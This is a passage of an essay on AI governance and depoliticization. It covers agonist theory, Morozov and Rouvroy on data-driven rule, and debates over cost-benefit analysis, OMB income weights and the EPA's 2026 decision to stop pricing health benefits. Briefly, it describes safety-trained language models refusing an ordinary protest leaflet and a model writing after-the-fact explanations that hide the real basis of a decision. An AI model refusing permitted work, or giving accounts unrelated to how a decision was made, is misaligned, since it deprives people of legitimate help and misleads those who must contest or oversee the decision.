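Agonists say much more about keeping disputes alive than about how to settle one for the time being, as a hospital must when it sets its budget before the financial year begins. Mouffe accepts that politics has to create order, and her consensus on democratic institutions presumably covers elections and majority votes. But her opponents accept these institutions too, and some critics conclude that agonism is no real alternative to existing liberal democracy.

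The problem is worse for Rancière. Olsen (2021), in *Rancière's Two Theses on Politics*, argues that Rancière's thought rests on a split between institutions, which in every social order depend on material inequality, and equality, which is necessarily immaterial. Olsen calls this dualism disempowering. If every institution depends on inequality, the theory offers little to people who want to build a better one. Rancière describes democracy as "the wrench of equality" jammed into the gears of domination, which suggests that he never meant to explain how to run institutions. That position is consistent, but somebody has to run them, and a critic of AI rule who relies on Rancière alone can't say who should.

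Critics also worry that agonism excuses domination by whoever fights best. Mouffe denies that the gap between power and legitimacy is unbridgeable. She says that any power that has imposed itself did so because some people recognized it as legitimate. She adds that this doesn't make all power legitimate, but a critic will want to know what standard separates legitimate from illegitimate power if every standard is a product of the contest. Some people also enter the contest with far fewer resources. Schaap (2020), in *Inequality, Loneliness, and Political Appearance*, concedes that radical democrats, himself included, sometimes concentrate on dramatic action and neglect conditions such as insecure work and everyday violence, which undermine people's capacity to act politically.

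An optimizer with *w* set at 0.3 has the advantage of protecting rural access whether or not the villagers can organize a march. Agonists can reply that somebody chose 0.3, and that villagers who can't organize won't be able to defend it when the next minister prefers 0.7. Both points are correct. People with little power need guarantees as well as a chance to contest decisions, and Mouffe's commitment to equality gives her a reason to support some guarantees. Her theory offers no way to tell how many a society can place beyond dispute before too little is left to contest.

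### Building contest into machines

Some designers of AI systems have taken agonism as a guide. In an early source for this work, the essay "Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?", the researcher Kate Crawford asked what might happen if people used a model of agonism to understand algorithms. She emphasized that people, algorithms and institutions constantly negotiate with one another. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) applies her idea to image generators. It suggests that developers might stop imposing a single standard on the pictures and show users the controversy. For instance, someone who asked for a portrait of a national hero might receive several that reflect rival views of him.

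*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes "contestability by design", which stresses human intervention during a system's development. It traces the political ideal behind contestable AI to Mouffe and recommends the "Agonistic Arena" as a metaphor for designers to work from. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation about public space, warns that a single score can erase structured disagreement and turn a political conflict into a technical issue of measurement. It proposes that cities collect and compare residents' conflicting values, negotiate between them, and encode the negotiated standards in both AI systems and physical designs. The negotiation could be a real contest, but encoding the result would close it, at least for a while, and physical designs such as roads would be harder to change later than the weights in an AI system.

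People can also be allowed to contest a decision without having any influence on it. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), which concerns novice designers, notes that participatory projects often push people toward harmony and so silence important disagreements. Even inviting disagreement can end in tokenism. If citizens argued in an agonistic arena for a year and the ministry kept *w* at 0.7 regardless, they would have had no power over the decision.

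Automated moderation could do a different kind of damage. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* separates antagonizing speech from "criticism", which it defines as disagreement that sticks to the issue and doesn't disparage anyone. The paper acknowledges that this category captures only one register of what Mouffe would regard as agonistic exchange. A city that allowed only this kind of criticism in its consultations would filter out much of the passion that she wants democracy to mobilize.

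Most of these proposals help people to question or shape one system. Mouffe's demand for real alternatives suggests having several systems. Each party would commission its own optimizer, with its own goals and plans, and voters would choose among them. Rancière's demand is harder to design for, because an arena needs rules about who may enter, and the farm workers without papers would have to dispute those rules from outside.

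## The critique of government by data: Morozov and Rouvroy

The agonists object that any choice of the weight *w* excludes somebody. The writer Evgeny Morozov and the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy describe losses that could occur even if citizens chose *w* well. Morozov argues that a tool can change which problem a society thinks it has. Rouvroy argues that a government can steer people without telling them what it expects of them, so they have nothing to dispute.

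### Solutionism

Morozov criticizes *solutionism* in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. Schüll quotes his definition in an interview with him, *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*. By this definition, solutionists recast politics, public health, education and law enforcement as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". Morozov doesn't object to solving problems, and he told NPR that technology has always been about that. He worries about how people define problems once so many technological solutions are at hand.

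One of Morozov's examples is BinCam, a trash can that photographs its contents and informs the owner's Facebook friends about the household's recycling. The bin may well increase recycling, but it treats waste as a matter of household habits. Friends comparing their bins may not ask why manufacturers use so much packaging.

*The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) describes a more serious case, in which people record data about their own lives and share it with insurers. In an invented example, an insurer covers 100 people. Half cost it €1,000 a year each and half cost €3,000, and it charges everyone €2,000. It then offers a discount to anyone whose fitness tracker shows good health. The 50 healthy customers accept and pay €1,000, so the insurer has to charge the other 50 €3,000 to cover its costs. A healthy person who refused the tracker on principle would pay nearly €3,000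 too.

Morozov predicts that once enough people share their data, others will stop seeing those who refuse as merely quirky and assume they have something to hide. Sharing data for a discount is then no longer a purely private bargain. A customer might hesitate over a coupon she doesn't need if she knew that someone "already working three jobs" could pay more as a result. Morozov fears that she will never consider this if she leaves such decisions to "electronic butlers", software that decides for her.

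In this example, the healthy stopped subsidizing the sick through 50 separate bargains, each sensible for the person who made it, and nobody voted on the change. The tracker also hides the causes of bad health. The unlucky customer may never exercise because she works three jobs, but the tracker records only that she doesn't exercise, so a possible debate about wages and working hours becomes a matter of her daily steps. In his 2014 essay "The Rise of Data and the Death of Politics", Morozov argued more generally that when a tool treats symptoms, it redefines the problem and the causes drop out of debate.

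The insurance case is a forecast, however, and a legislature could keep it from coming true by forbidding insurers to use tracker data. Debate over such a ban would put the subsidy back on the political agenda. Treating a symptom also does not always distract people from its cause, since doctors relieve pain while they look for what produces it. Morozov's examples show only that tools could draw attention away from causes, and he needs evidence that this happens.

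Morozov's position can also favor the status quo. If a city rejected smart parking meters until it had dealt with the causes of car dependence, drivers would keep circling for a space in the meantime. He accepts that politics has drawbacks, and says that people should sometimes tolerate "more risk, imperfection, improvisation, and inefficiency" for its sake. That is reasonable to ask of people who can easily bear the inefficiency, but harder to ask of a patient on a waiting list.

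### O'Reilly's algorithmic regulation

The publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly, whom Morozov attacks by name, made the case for *algorithmic regulation* in Beyond Transparency's *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*. He observes that car electronics, autopilots and spam filters all regulate something, and he lists what successful systems have in common:

1. a deep understanding of the desired outcome;
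2. real-time measurement of whether the system is achieving it;
3. algorithms that make adjustments as new data arrive;
4. periodic, deeper analysis of whether the algorithms themselves are correct.

O'Reilly would keep legislatures. Laws would still specify "goals, rights, outcomes, authorities, and limits", while officials would constantly revise the detailed regulations, as programmers revise code. He has a point about existing rules. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him that colleagues had rejected a change as illegal. When the officer asked to see the law, it turned out to be a policy somebody had introduced 20 years earlier.

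He also warns that officials who collect data for one purpose will find others, so he wants strict limits on reuse. He wants the data to be auditable and, wherever possible, open to the public. He also wants tests of whether a system serves its original goal, as well as whether people comply with its rules. A government that followed this advice would hide less than most governments do now.

The first condition is the weak point. In February 2014 McCormick asked O'Reilly whether conflicting values make it fail for "wicked problems", in which people dispute even what the problem is. O'Reilly's best example is the central bank, which he says has clear desired outcomes. Yet the US Federal Reserve has to pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, and its mandate doesn't specify how much unemployment to accept in order to lower inflation by a percentage point. O'Reilly is probably right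 that most people accept the Federal Reserve's role even when they would have preferred another decision. But they are agreeing about who should decide, which they can do without agreeing about ends.

His example of taxis is less convincing. He writes that passenger ratings protect customers better than government rules, and that in ride-sharing services such as Lyft they replace regulation entirely, "seemingly with no ill effect". P2P Foundation's *Open Data and the Future of Civic Innovation* quotes Morozov's sarcastic summary: why ban drivers from dumping sandwich wrappers on the back seat if a one-star rating will punish them? A rating may be better than a law for sandwich wrappers, but passengers don't rate a driver's pay or the traffic in streets where they don't live. Rehak similarly observes that the designers of ride-hailing software would model prices and the driver's rating, but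 probably not the driver's happiness, which would greatly interest a union.

Rehak's discussion of "apolitical optimization" helps show where O'Reilly's conditions hold. He compares three uses of AI. In the first, AI uses vibration data from sensors to predict when a machine part will fail, and hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method. In the second, a school wants pupils to learn more and adopts software that uses data on their behavior and social connections to set each pupil's path. Parents may share the goal but object to the surveillance or to the teacher's reduced role. In the third, a government wants AI to make "better" political decisions, a goal that is circular in the same way as the hope for an apolitical end to world hunger.

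The school example shows that a clear outcome isn't enough for O'Reilly's purposes. The rights and limits in his laws could rule out some methods in advance, but legislators would have to revisit the subject whenever software offered a method they hadn't foreseen.

Rehak also gives what may be the best example of a redefined problem. He argues that the real obstacle in climate policy is power, whereas enthusiasts for AI often assume that governments lack information. More data on deforestation or overfishing, he says, mostly shows known problems in greater detail. If he is right, a ministry that bought a better monitoring system would be treating a problem of power as a lack of information. He overstates this a little, since better data can also show who is responsible and so make it harder for them to avoid acting.

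### Government through profiles

Morozov drew on an older warning by the German legal scholar Spiros Simitis, which *The private and the public* quotes. Simitis feared that institutions would use data to adapt people to a model patient, taxpayer or employee instead of improving their "capacity to act and to decide". Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns developed a theory of how this could happen without anyone giving an order.

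Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, call government by data *algorithmic governmentality*. "Governmentality" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for the ways authorities shape conduct. The algorithmic form relies on collecting and analyzing masses of data to model, anticipate and influence what people might do. Rouvroy and Berns divide it into three stages, which merge in practice.

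The process starts when companies and governments store traces of purchases, journeys and even the use of a word, often before anyone knows what the data will be for. People tend to leave these traces behind rather than hand them over, so consent plays little part. Each trace also seems too trivial and raw to mislead anyone.

Software then searches the data for correlations and derives hypotheses from them, whereas traditional statisticians tested hypotheses that somebody had already proposed. The resulting patterns appear to belong to reality itself, so they look more objective than any theory.

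Finally, an organization matches people to profiles and acts before they do, often by altering their surroundings. Rouvroy and Berns give the example of an unnamed airline. A traveler looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa and sees a price of €180. She searches elsewhere, returns half an hour later and finds the price is now €230, because the website has classed her as a captive customer. On another computer, she would still see €180. The airline is counting on her to buy in alarm before she thinks. It has given her no rule to object to and hasn't asked her reasons for traveling.

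The ministry in premise 4 announces its choice and calls it technical, but the airline announces nothing. The traveler knows which pages she visited, but not what the company inferred from them. Rouvroy's *The end(s) of critique* (2013) contrasts government by data with law. A driver who breaks a speed limit knows the rule, has chosen to disobey it and can argue her case before a judge. She has no such chance if her car won't exceed the limit. Rouvroy defends the slowness and inefficiency of courts because delay gives people a time and a place to contest norms. She grants that profiling may produce less anxious conformity than visible surveillance, since people can't adjust to norms they can't see.

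Rouvroy and Berns reach much the same conclusion about insurance as Morozov. Prices that followed each person's risk exactly would end the sharing of risk, which is the purpose of insurance. In their view, people who call such pricing more objective are forgetting a political choice.

### Whether the systems must work

Rouvroy deliberately sets aside whether algorithmic predictions are valid, which is a risky omission. Rehak reports that predictive policing software was accurate less than 1 percent of the time in some cases, and in others pointed disproportionately to Black neighborhoods. He explains that, unlike forecasts of weather, which follows physical laws, forecasts from social data hold only if people keep behaving as they did before.

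Such failures weaken Rouvroy's claim that algorithmic government separates people from their ability to disobey, because a useless crime forecast prevents no crimes. They do less to weaken her claim that such government bypasses people's reasons, because the police may still patrol the places marked on the map and stop people who never learn why.

Rouvroy and Berns add that the operators of a system may not recognize its errors as errors. A program that screens for fraud or terrorism is meant to catch every true case, so its operators don't treat false alarms as failures, though the people falsely accused do. The Dutch families wrongly accused of welfare fraud didn't need to understand a profile to know the accusation was false, and their case became a scandal.

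*Lecture I* (2024), on governing what it calls the Algorithmic City, takes a more moderate view of these systems' power. It holds that algorithms, despite their technical limits, allow more comprehensive enforcement than law does, especially on platforms that control people's access to one another. It also warns that the prospect of perfect enforcement makes people imagine that they can settle on the right norms, build a system to implement them and "then forget about governance". Officials could make that mistake even with a system that worked badly.

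### Whether there is a norm to dispute

The claim that data-driven rule states no norms depends on a contrast with older statistics. The French statistician Alain Desrosières argued that official figures rest on conventions about what to count as equivalent, such as who counts as unemployed. People can therefore cite a figure in a debate and also dispute the figure itself. Rouvroy accepts this, and says that benchmarks fit well with fair procedure because people can ideally negotiate the measure. By her account, a published hospital target gives citizens something new to argue about. She objects to data mining, which she thinks needs no agreement about what to count as equivalent.

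But data mining also involves conventions. Rehak points out that crime-mapping software usually works from the types and locations of past crimes. If its designers added the financial damage each crime caused, the map would mark business districts and trading centers as the places to watch. Leaving damage out is a decision about which crimes matter, and anyone who knew of it could dispute it. Rouvroy and Berns acknowledge that these systems reflect their designers' intentions and views of the world. So the absence of a stated norm often has more to do with operators not publishing their choices than with the nature of correlation.

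Rouvroy and Berns have a partial answer. A system that keeps revising its profiles may classify someone in a way even its operator can't put into words, and she couldn't learn from its published general aim why it picked her out. This is a good reason not to use such systems for some decisions. When Rouvroy and Berns wrote, European data protection law already restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, but they note that it covered only personal data and that profiling can work with anonymous data.

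*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) expresses doubt that further rules of this kind would be enough. It criticizes the European model of individual rights and the decentralized American approach for evading the question of who gave these systems authority to govern. It proposes moving the discussion "from audits and ethics to authority and law". The question of who authorized a system is better than the question of whether a norm exists, because a community might knowingly authorize a system of profiles, or reject one that explained every decision.

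### Systems that read arguments

Rouvroy and Berns wrote about profiling years before officials could use language models, which take in and produce arguments. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) extends Foucault's ideas to generative AI and describes AI as an instrument of "governance by data" that suppresses deviations from what institutions consider rational. Its examples in that passage are predictive policing, criminal justice assessments and automated decisions on eligibility for health care. These all sort people, which Rouvroy and Berns's theory already covered, and they don't show that the theory fits a system people can argue with.

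For example, a benefits office might stop a claimant's payment because she missed an appointment, and she might write back that her child was in hospital that day. A profile might contain only the missed appointment, whereas a language model could read her letter, ask for proof and cite the rule it was applying. She could then reply that the rule was unfair. Rouvroy says algorithmic government avoids this kind of encounter. Rehak holds that meaning can't matter to a language model, because it recombines words statistically. Even if that were so, the claimant would have a stated reason that she could take to a court.

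The office could also use the model to hide how it made a decision. A risk score might already have stopped the payment, and the model might only write a plausible explanation afterward. The claimant would then be arguing against reasons that had played no part in the decision.

*Lecture I* also points out that a law has to tell people what to do, because it relies on them to comply, but systems built on language models with safety training "don't need to proceed by way of our will". A model can refuse to draft a protest leaflet without persuading the user that the leaflet is wrong. The user may get a courteous explanation and even win the argument, but the people who wrote the restriction won't necessarily hear about it. A clerk who had heard the same excuse from 40 parents might tell her manager that the appointments rule was a bad one. A ministry that replaced her with a language model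 would have to arrange for it to report such complaints, and for someone with the power to change the rule to read them.

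## Cost-benefit analysis: its critics and its defenders

*Cost-benefit analysis* compares policies by adding up their gains and losses in money. American presidents since Carter and Reagan have required agencies to analyze their major rules this way, which Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* calls a "technocratic practice". In 1993 President Clinton told agencies to choose the approach that maximizes net benefits unless a statute required something else. He let them consider equity and other things that are hard to price, so officials have never had to decide by the arithmetic alone. Still, cost-benefit analysis is the nearest thing most governments have to an objective function, and people have argued about it for more than 40 years.

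### How the method works

Analysts start with what people would pay for each effect of a policy. If 1,000 commuters would each pay $200 a year for a quicker journey, a road that provides it has benefits of $200,000 a year. Where no market exists, analysts infer a price from behavior, such as how much more buyers pay for a house on a quiet street, or they survey people about what they would pay.

Analysts can also ask how much money people would accept to give something up, which is often more than they would pay to keep it. A village might pay $1 million to save its river from a dam but refuse to sell the river for less than $5 million. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the analysis of federal rules, explained in 2023 that the two measures "differ in who starts with the good or service". So the analyst has to decide whether the village already has a right to its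 river before she can price it. OMB didn't favor either measure and left the choice to agencies' professional judgment.

The *value of a statistical life* extends the method to the risk of death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. OMB notes that in practice, estimates generally come from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If a roofer accepts an additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death for another $1,000 a year, the value is again $10 million. None of these people has named a price for a certain death, their own or anyone else's. Agencies apply one average to everybody, although rich people would typically pay more for safety than poor people.

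The analyst then subtracts the costs from the benefits. The usual justification is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay compensation.

Suppose a rule brings $100 million to one group and costs $90 million to another, whose members earn half as much. The winners could pay the losers $90 million and keep $10 million, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test. But nobody makes the winners pay, and the poorer group is left $90 million worse off.

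This calculation treats a dollar as worth the same to both groups, whereas most economists think an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. They use a number called an *elasticity* to describe how fast a dollar's value falls as income rises. Each group's dollars then get a weight:

weight = (group's income ÷ median income)^(−elasticity)

If the winners earn the median income, their dollars have a weight of 1. At an elasticity of 1.4, the figure OMB chose in 2023, each of the losers' dollars has a weight of 0.5^(−1.4), or about 2.64. Their $90 million loss then counts as about $238 million, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test.

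This rule would fail at any elasticity above about 0.15, so experts who disagreed about the exact figure could still agree about the rule. For other rules the exact figure would matter. The British government uses 1.3, according to comments that OMB recorded, and Daniel Acland and David Greenberg estimated 1.6 in a 2023 survey of the evidence. The table also includes another rule that has the same benefits but costs the losers only $35 million.

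| Elasticity | Weight on losers' dollars | Weighted cost of the $90 million rule | Weighted cost of the $35 million rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $90 million (passes) | $35 million (passes) |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | $222 million (fails) | $86 million (passes) |
| 1.4 | 2.64 | $238 million (fails) | $92 million (passes) |
| 1.6 | 3.03 | $273 million (fails) | $106 million (fails) |

An analyst who leaves out the weights is using the top row. OMB points out that this is also a set of weights, which treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

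### What the critics object to

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, made the best-known case against cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that life, health and nature have no meaningful price, and that analysts who need one end up inventing it. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed a limit on arsenic in drinking water, it had no monetary value for a case of non-fatal bladder cancer, so it used one for chronic bronchitis. Analysts leave a harm out of the total if they can't find even a substitute value. Ackerman and Heinzerling also deny that a statistical life is only a lot of small risks added together. If a factory's smoke kills one of its 100,000 neighbors each year, the factory has killed a person as well as imposing a small risk on all of them.

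A defender will answer that every safety budget puts an implicit price on life. A highway department that could save a life by spending $50 million on a junction, and doesn't, has limited what it will spend to save a life, whether or not it admits this. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the department should have started from the price. A town that spends $2 million searching for a lost child hasn't decided that she is worth $2 million, and it would learn little about its duty to her by studying how much extra roofers are paid for dangerous work.

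The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that such a study would miss how people value goods in different ways as well as in different amounts. They use a hammer, respect a colleague and love a child. Willingness to pay measures how much a consumer wants something for herself, while a citizen who wants to protect a forest may be making a claim about what everyone ought to do. If she refuses to name a price in a survey, analysts may discard her answer as a protest, though it could be the most informative answer she has. Anderson similarly doubts the wage studies, because a miner who takes a dangerous job to feed his children may be showing what he thinks he owes them rather than how little he values his life.

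What people would pay also depends on how much money they have. If the health ministry in the earlier example set the weight *w* by asking residents what they would pay, and people in the city were richer than farmers, short waits would get a higher weight even if both groups cared equally about their health. Weighting the answers by income could correct this. It wouldn't satisfy Anderson, because the ministry would still be using prices to decide. But she offers public deliberation instead of a formula, and the ministry would still have to divide its budget afterward.

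Another philosopher, Henry Richardson, complains in "The Stupidity of the Cost-Benefit Standard" (2000) that the method prevents people from learning. He objects to making net benefits the test of a good decision, though not to collecting information about costs and benefits, because the test takes people's valuations as fixed before they deliberate. Intelligent people revise their aims when they find out what those aims involve. In the example of Habermas's pragmatistic model, some city voters became more generous when they learned how little mobile clinics would cost. A survey from the month before would have recorded only their earlier preferences. An analyst could repeat the survey, but she would then be relying on a public discussion that her method doesn't provide.

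*Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, offers an explanation for why so many agencies adopted cost-benefit analysis despite the faults its critics find in it. Porter compares the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees, with the elite state engineers of 19th-century France. The French engineers calculated too, but they had enough prestige to rely on their own judgment. The Corps had to defend its projects against utilities, railroads and rival agencies, so it developed strict rules of calculation to keep its decisions from looking like favors. In Porter's view, officials turn to numbers when outsiders don't trust them. His history helps the critics because it finds a political fight behind a technical routine. But it is also awkward for them. The Corps showed its arithmetic because its opponents were strong enough to demand it, and officials whom nobody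 can challenge seldom have to show how they reached their decisions.

### What the defenders reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who headed the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, thinks people can accept the results of cost-benefit analysis without agreeing on why. He calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a libertarian might all support taking lead out of gasoline because it poisons children and costs little to remove, even if they disagree about why poisoning children is wrong. This answers the charge that government by formula presupposes agreement about ends, since people need to agree only on the outcome. The answer works best when benefits and costs are far apart. Whether the rule with $100 million in benefits and $90 million in costs passes depends on how much weight the losers' dollars get, and people who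 disagreed about that weight would have to argue about the theory after all.

Critics and defenders both cite the regulation of lead as evidence. In 1985, under President Reagan, the EPA cut the amount of lead allowed in leaded gasoline by about 90 percent after its analysts found that the benefits far exceeded the costs. But Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in a 2005 article that the first limits on lead, in the 1970s, would probably have failed a cost-benefit test, because researchers had not yet measured much of the damage.

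Sunstein also argues that the public often gets risks wrong. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so a much-reported waste dump can frighten them more than a deadlier pollutant that never makes the news. An official who can compare the size of each risk is less likely to be swayed by news coverage. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others have replied that ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, fairly shared or potentially catastrophic, none of which appears in a count of deaths. Someone who knows the dump is fairly safe may still think the company had no right to put it there, and that objection is not a factual mistake that analysts can correct.

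The law professors Matthew Adler and Eric Posner think earlier defenders justified cost-benefit analysis in the wrong way. In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), they give up the Kaldor-Hicks test as a moral justification, since a payment that the winners could make but don't is no use to the losers. They defend the method as a decision procedure that officials can follow and outsiders can check, and that tends to improve people's lives overall. A nurse can sort patients by pulse and blood pressure without believing that health consists of those two numbers. Similarly, Adler and Posner can accept much of what Anderson says about value and still recommend the method, with corrections where people lack information or where differences in wealth distort the result. They add that well-being isn't the only thing that matters, so officials may have to consider rights or fairness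 separately. Their defense depends on how agencies behave, so a critic could defeat it by showing that another procedure does better.

Adler has since proposed an alternative to adding up dollars. In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), he recommends a *social welfare function*, which scores each person's well-being under each policy and then combines the scores. Suppose that a government can raise a well-off person from 80 to 90 or a badly off person from 20 to 29. A utilitarian would add up the points and help the well-off person, who would gain 10 points rather than 9. A *prioritarian* gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. One who added the square roots of the scores would help the badly off person, whose gain would count as 0.91 against 0.54. Adler favors the prioritarian approach and openly defends it as an ethical position rather than a finding. But his function requires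 a scale for comparing people's well-being, and citizens disagree about that too.

Many defenders also claim that the choices officials make at their discretion are easier to see when they are stated as numbers. If an official reports only that she has struck a reasonable balance, her critics have little to dispute. If she publishes a figure of $10 million per life and a weight of 1 on every dollar, they can challenge either number or ask why her colleagues used a different one last year.

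### Income weights in Circular A-4

Circular A-4 contains OMB's instructions to agencies on how to analyze their rules. In November 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 version after publishing a draft, sending it to outside reviewers and inviting comments. The new circular allowed agencies to weight gains and losses by income and to treat the weighted total as their main estimate, provided they also published the traditional one.

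OMB's written replies to the comments record an argument about ends, made largely in the language of economics. The economist William Nordhaus and the American Lung Association supported the weights. The American Petroleum Institute, among the opponents, argued that economists cannot compare one group's welfare with another's. Supporters replied that every cost-benefit analysis makes such comparisons, because adding up dollars requires an assumption about what a dollar is worth to each person.

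Other opponents objected that weighting is a value judgment. OMB insisted that measuring welfare is descriptive and becomes normative only when somebody bases a decision on it. OMB is right that researchers can estimate how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer, for instance from how they handle financial risk or how happy they say they are. But agencies produce these analyses to inform decisions, and no estimate could show that a government ought to care more about total welfare than total dollars. OMB itself quotes a textbook's statement that applying the Kaldor-Hicks test without paying compensation "necessarily involves a value judgment", so its opponents were defending a value judgment too.

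The practical objections were harder to answer. The cost of a limit on carbon emissions might fall on a manufacturer, on its workers through lower wages, or on its customers through higher prices, and an analyst has to know which before she can apply a weight. Because weighting was optional, agencies might also have used it only when it helped their case. OMB relied on the requirement to show both totals, which would at least have let readers see what difference the weights made.

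OMB told agencies not to apply income weights to the value of a statistical life, reasoning that using one average for everyone already does the same job. If willingness to pay for safety falls with income at the same elasticity of 1.4 used for the weights, a woman on half the median income would pay the average divided by 2.64, and a weight of 2.64 would bring her back to exactly 1. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* disputes the assumption that the weight and the difference in willingness to pay cancel out. If willingness to pay fell more slowly, at an elasticity of 1, she would pay half the average and count for 1.32, while a man on twice the median income would count for 0.76. An agency that weighted everything consistently would then give his life less protection than hers.

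The weights lasted little more than a year. In the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on January 31, President Trump directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the old one. He gave no reason for dropping the weights. In April the White House did the same with Circular A-94, a companion document. The January order also required agencies to name ten rules for repeal for every new one, and to keep the total added cost of the year's new rules "significantly less than zero". Benefits don't count toward that limit, so a rule that saved a thousand lives would use up as much of the allowance as an equally expensive rule that saved none.

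The defenders can claim the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 as a success for openness. OMB put a number on how much more a poor person's dollar matters, so opponents knew exactly what to attack, and a newly elected president revoked the revision, though few voters can have had it in mind. The reversal was much less open, because it restored a weight of 1 on every dollar, which most readers won't recognize as a weight.

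Counting every dollar the same by default can hide a rule's main effect. Equitable Growth (2023), a think tank that supported the weights, recalls a 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food aid. The official analysis recorded billions of dollars in cuts only as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. The recipients' loss and the government's gain canceled out, so the cuts did not change the total. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center now want the White House to exempt such rules from its requirements because they think the analysis gives little useful guidance on them.

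### The EPA stops pricing health

In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on pollution from the gas turbines that power plants use. Observers disagreed even about whether it tightened or weakened the standards. Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines* compares the new limits with those of 2006, while the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* compares them with the Biden administration's proposal.

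The accompanying analysis attracted more attention than the limits because it no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, or soot. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change would apply to every proposal from the EPA's air office. The EPA said its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision" and it was dropping them "to rectify this error". It said it would keep measuring emissions and would price the benefits again once it trusted its models.

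These benefits had often been large. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) reports that the EPA expected its stricter 2024 soot standard to prevent 4,500 early deaths and produce up to $46 billion in net health benefits by 2032.

Ackerman and Heinzerling might seem to have won. The EPA's complaint about false precision could have come from their book *Priceless*, and an agency spokeswoman insisted that "not monetizing" health effects was different from not considering them. Mondaq's commentary argues that the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to set limits without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits, perhaps because Congress understood that people recoil from pricing life.

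But the EPA removed dollar values only from the benefits. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the analysis focuses only on costs to the regulated industry, which are also estimates. Richard Revesz, a law professor who had headed the White House office responsible for the 2023 circular, says in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits are easier to ignore if costs have a dollar figure and benefits don't. A critic who rejects putting prices on lives would want an analysis that set the expected deaths beside the expected costs and left officials to defend their choice between them.

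Joseph Goffman, who ran the air office under Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits* that the agency could have handled the uncertainty by publishing a range of estimates, as it had in the past. It had apparently done so for turbines, since *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that a 2024 analysis put the benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year. The Trump administration hadn't abandoned cost-benefit analysis generally. In April 2026, the Transportation Department began to require one for its own rules, or a reasoned explanation for leaving it out, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*.

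The EPA called its decision the correction of an error, as premise 4 of the depoliticization objection predicts. But it failed to keep the decision quiet. Reporters and former officials had learned what to look for from years of published figures, and one outlet ran a headline accusing the agency of valuing human life at zero dollars. If the EPA had always relied on unexplained judgment, nobody could have noticed a missing number.

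Outsiders could even fill the gap. In 2026 the EPA also repealed climate standards for vehicles, claiming savings of more than $1.3 trillion, and for power plants, claiming about $310 billion (Jones 2026, *EPA Emissions Repeal*). In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the standards for light-duty vehicles and power plants would do about $780 billion of harm through air pollution, on top of the damage to the climate. The figures don't cover exactly the same rules, so they shouldn't be subtracted from one another, but they give opponents of the repeals something definite to argue from.

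However, most of the people able to argue were economists, lawyers and former officials. Someone who lives beside a power plant can understand a forecast of 4,500 early deaths, but she would need expert help to dispute a claim about a model's uncertainty. The experts who did dispute it had no power to change the decision. A week after the $780 billion estimate appeared, Jones reported that part of the power plant repeal would take effect on November 16.

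## Citizens choose the ends, machines choose the means

Defenders of AI rule usually propose that the public set the goals and machines find the policies that best achieve them. Few claim that a machine can work out what a society ought to want. This is the strongest reply to the depoliticization objection because it accepts that ranking outcomes is a political question, which these defenders say citizens should settle. A farmer who disliked the weight *w* would then have been outvoted by her fellow citizens rather than overruled by an analyst.

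### The magical decision box

Sætra builds his 2020 defense of an AI technocracy on three premises:

1. People should judge policies by the fundamental moral values of their society, and finding these values is the first purpose of politics.
2. A society should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than humans at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering, and complex social and economic questions.

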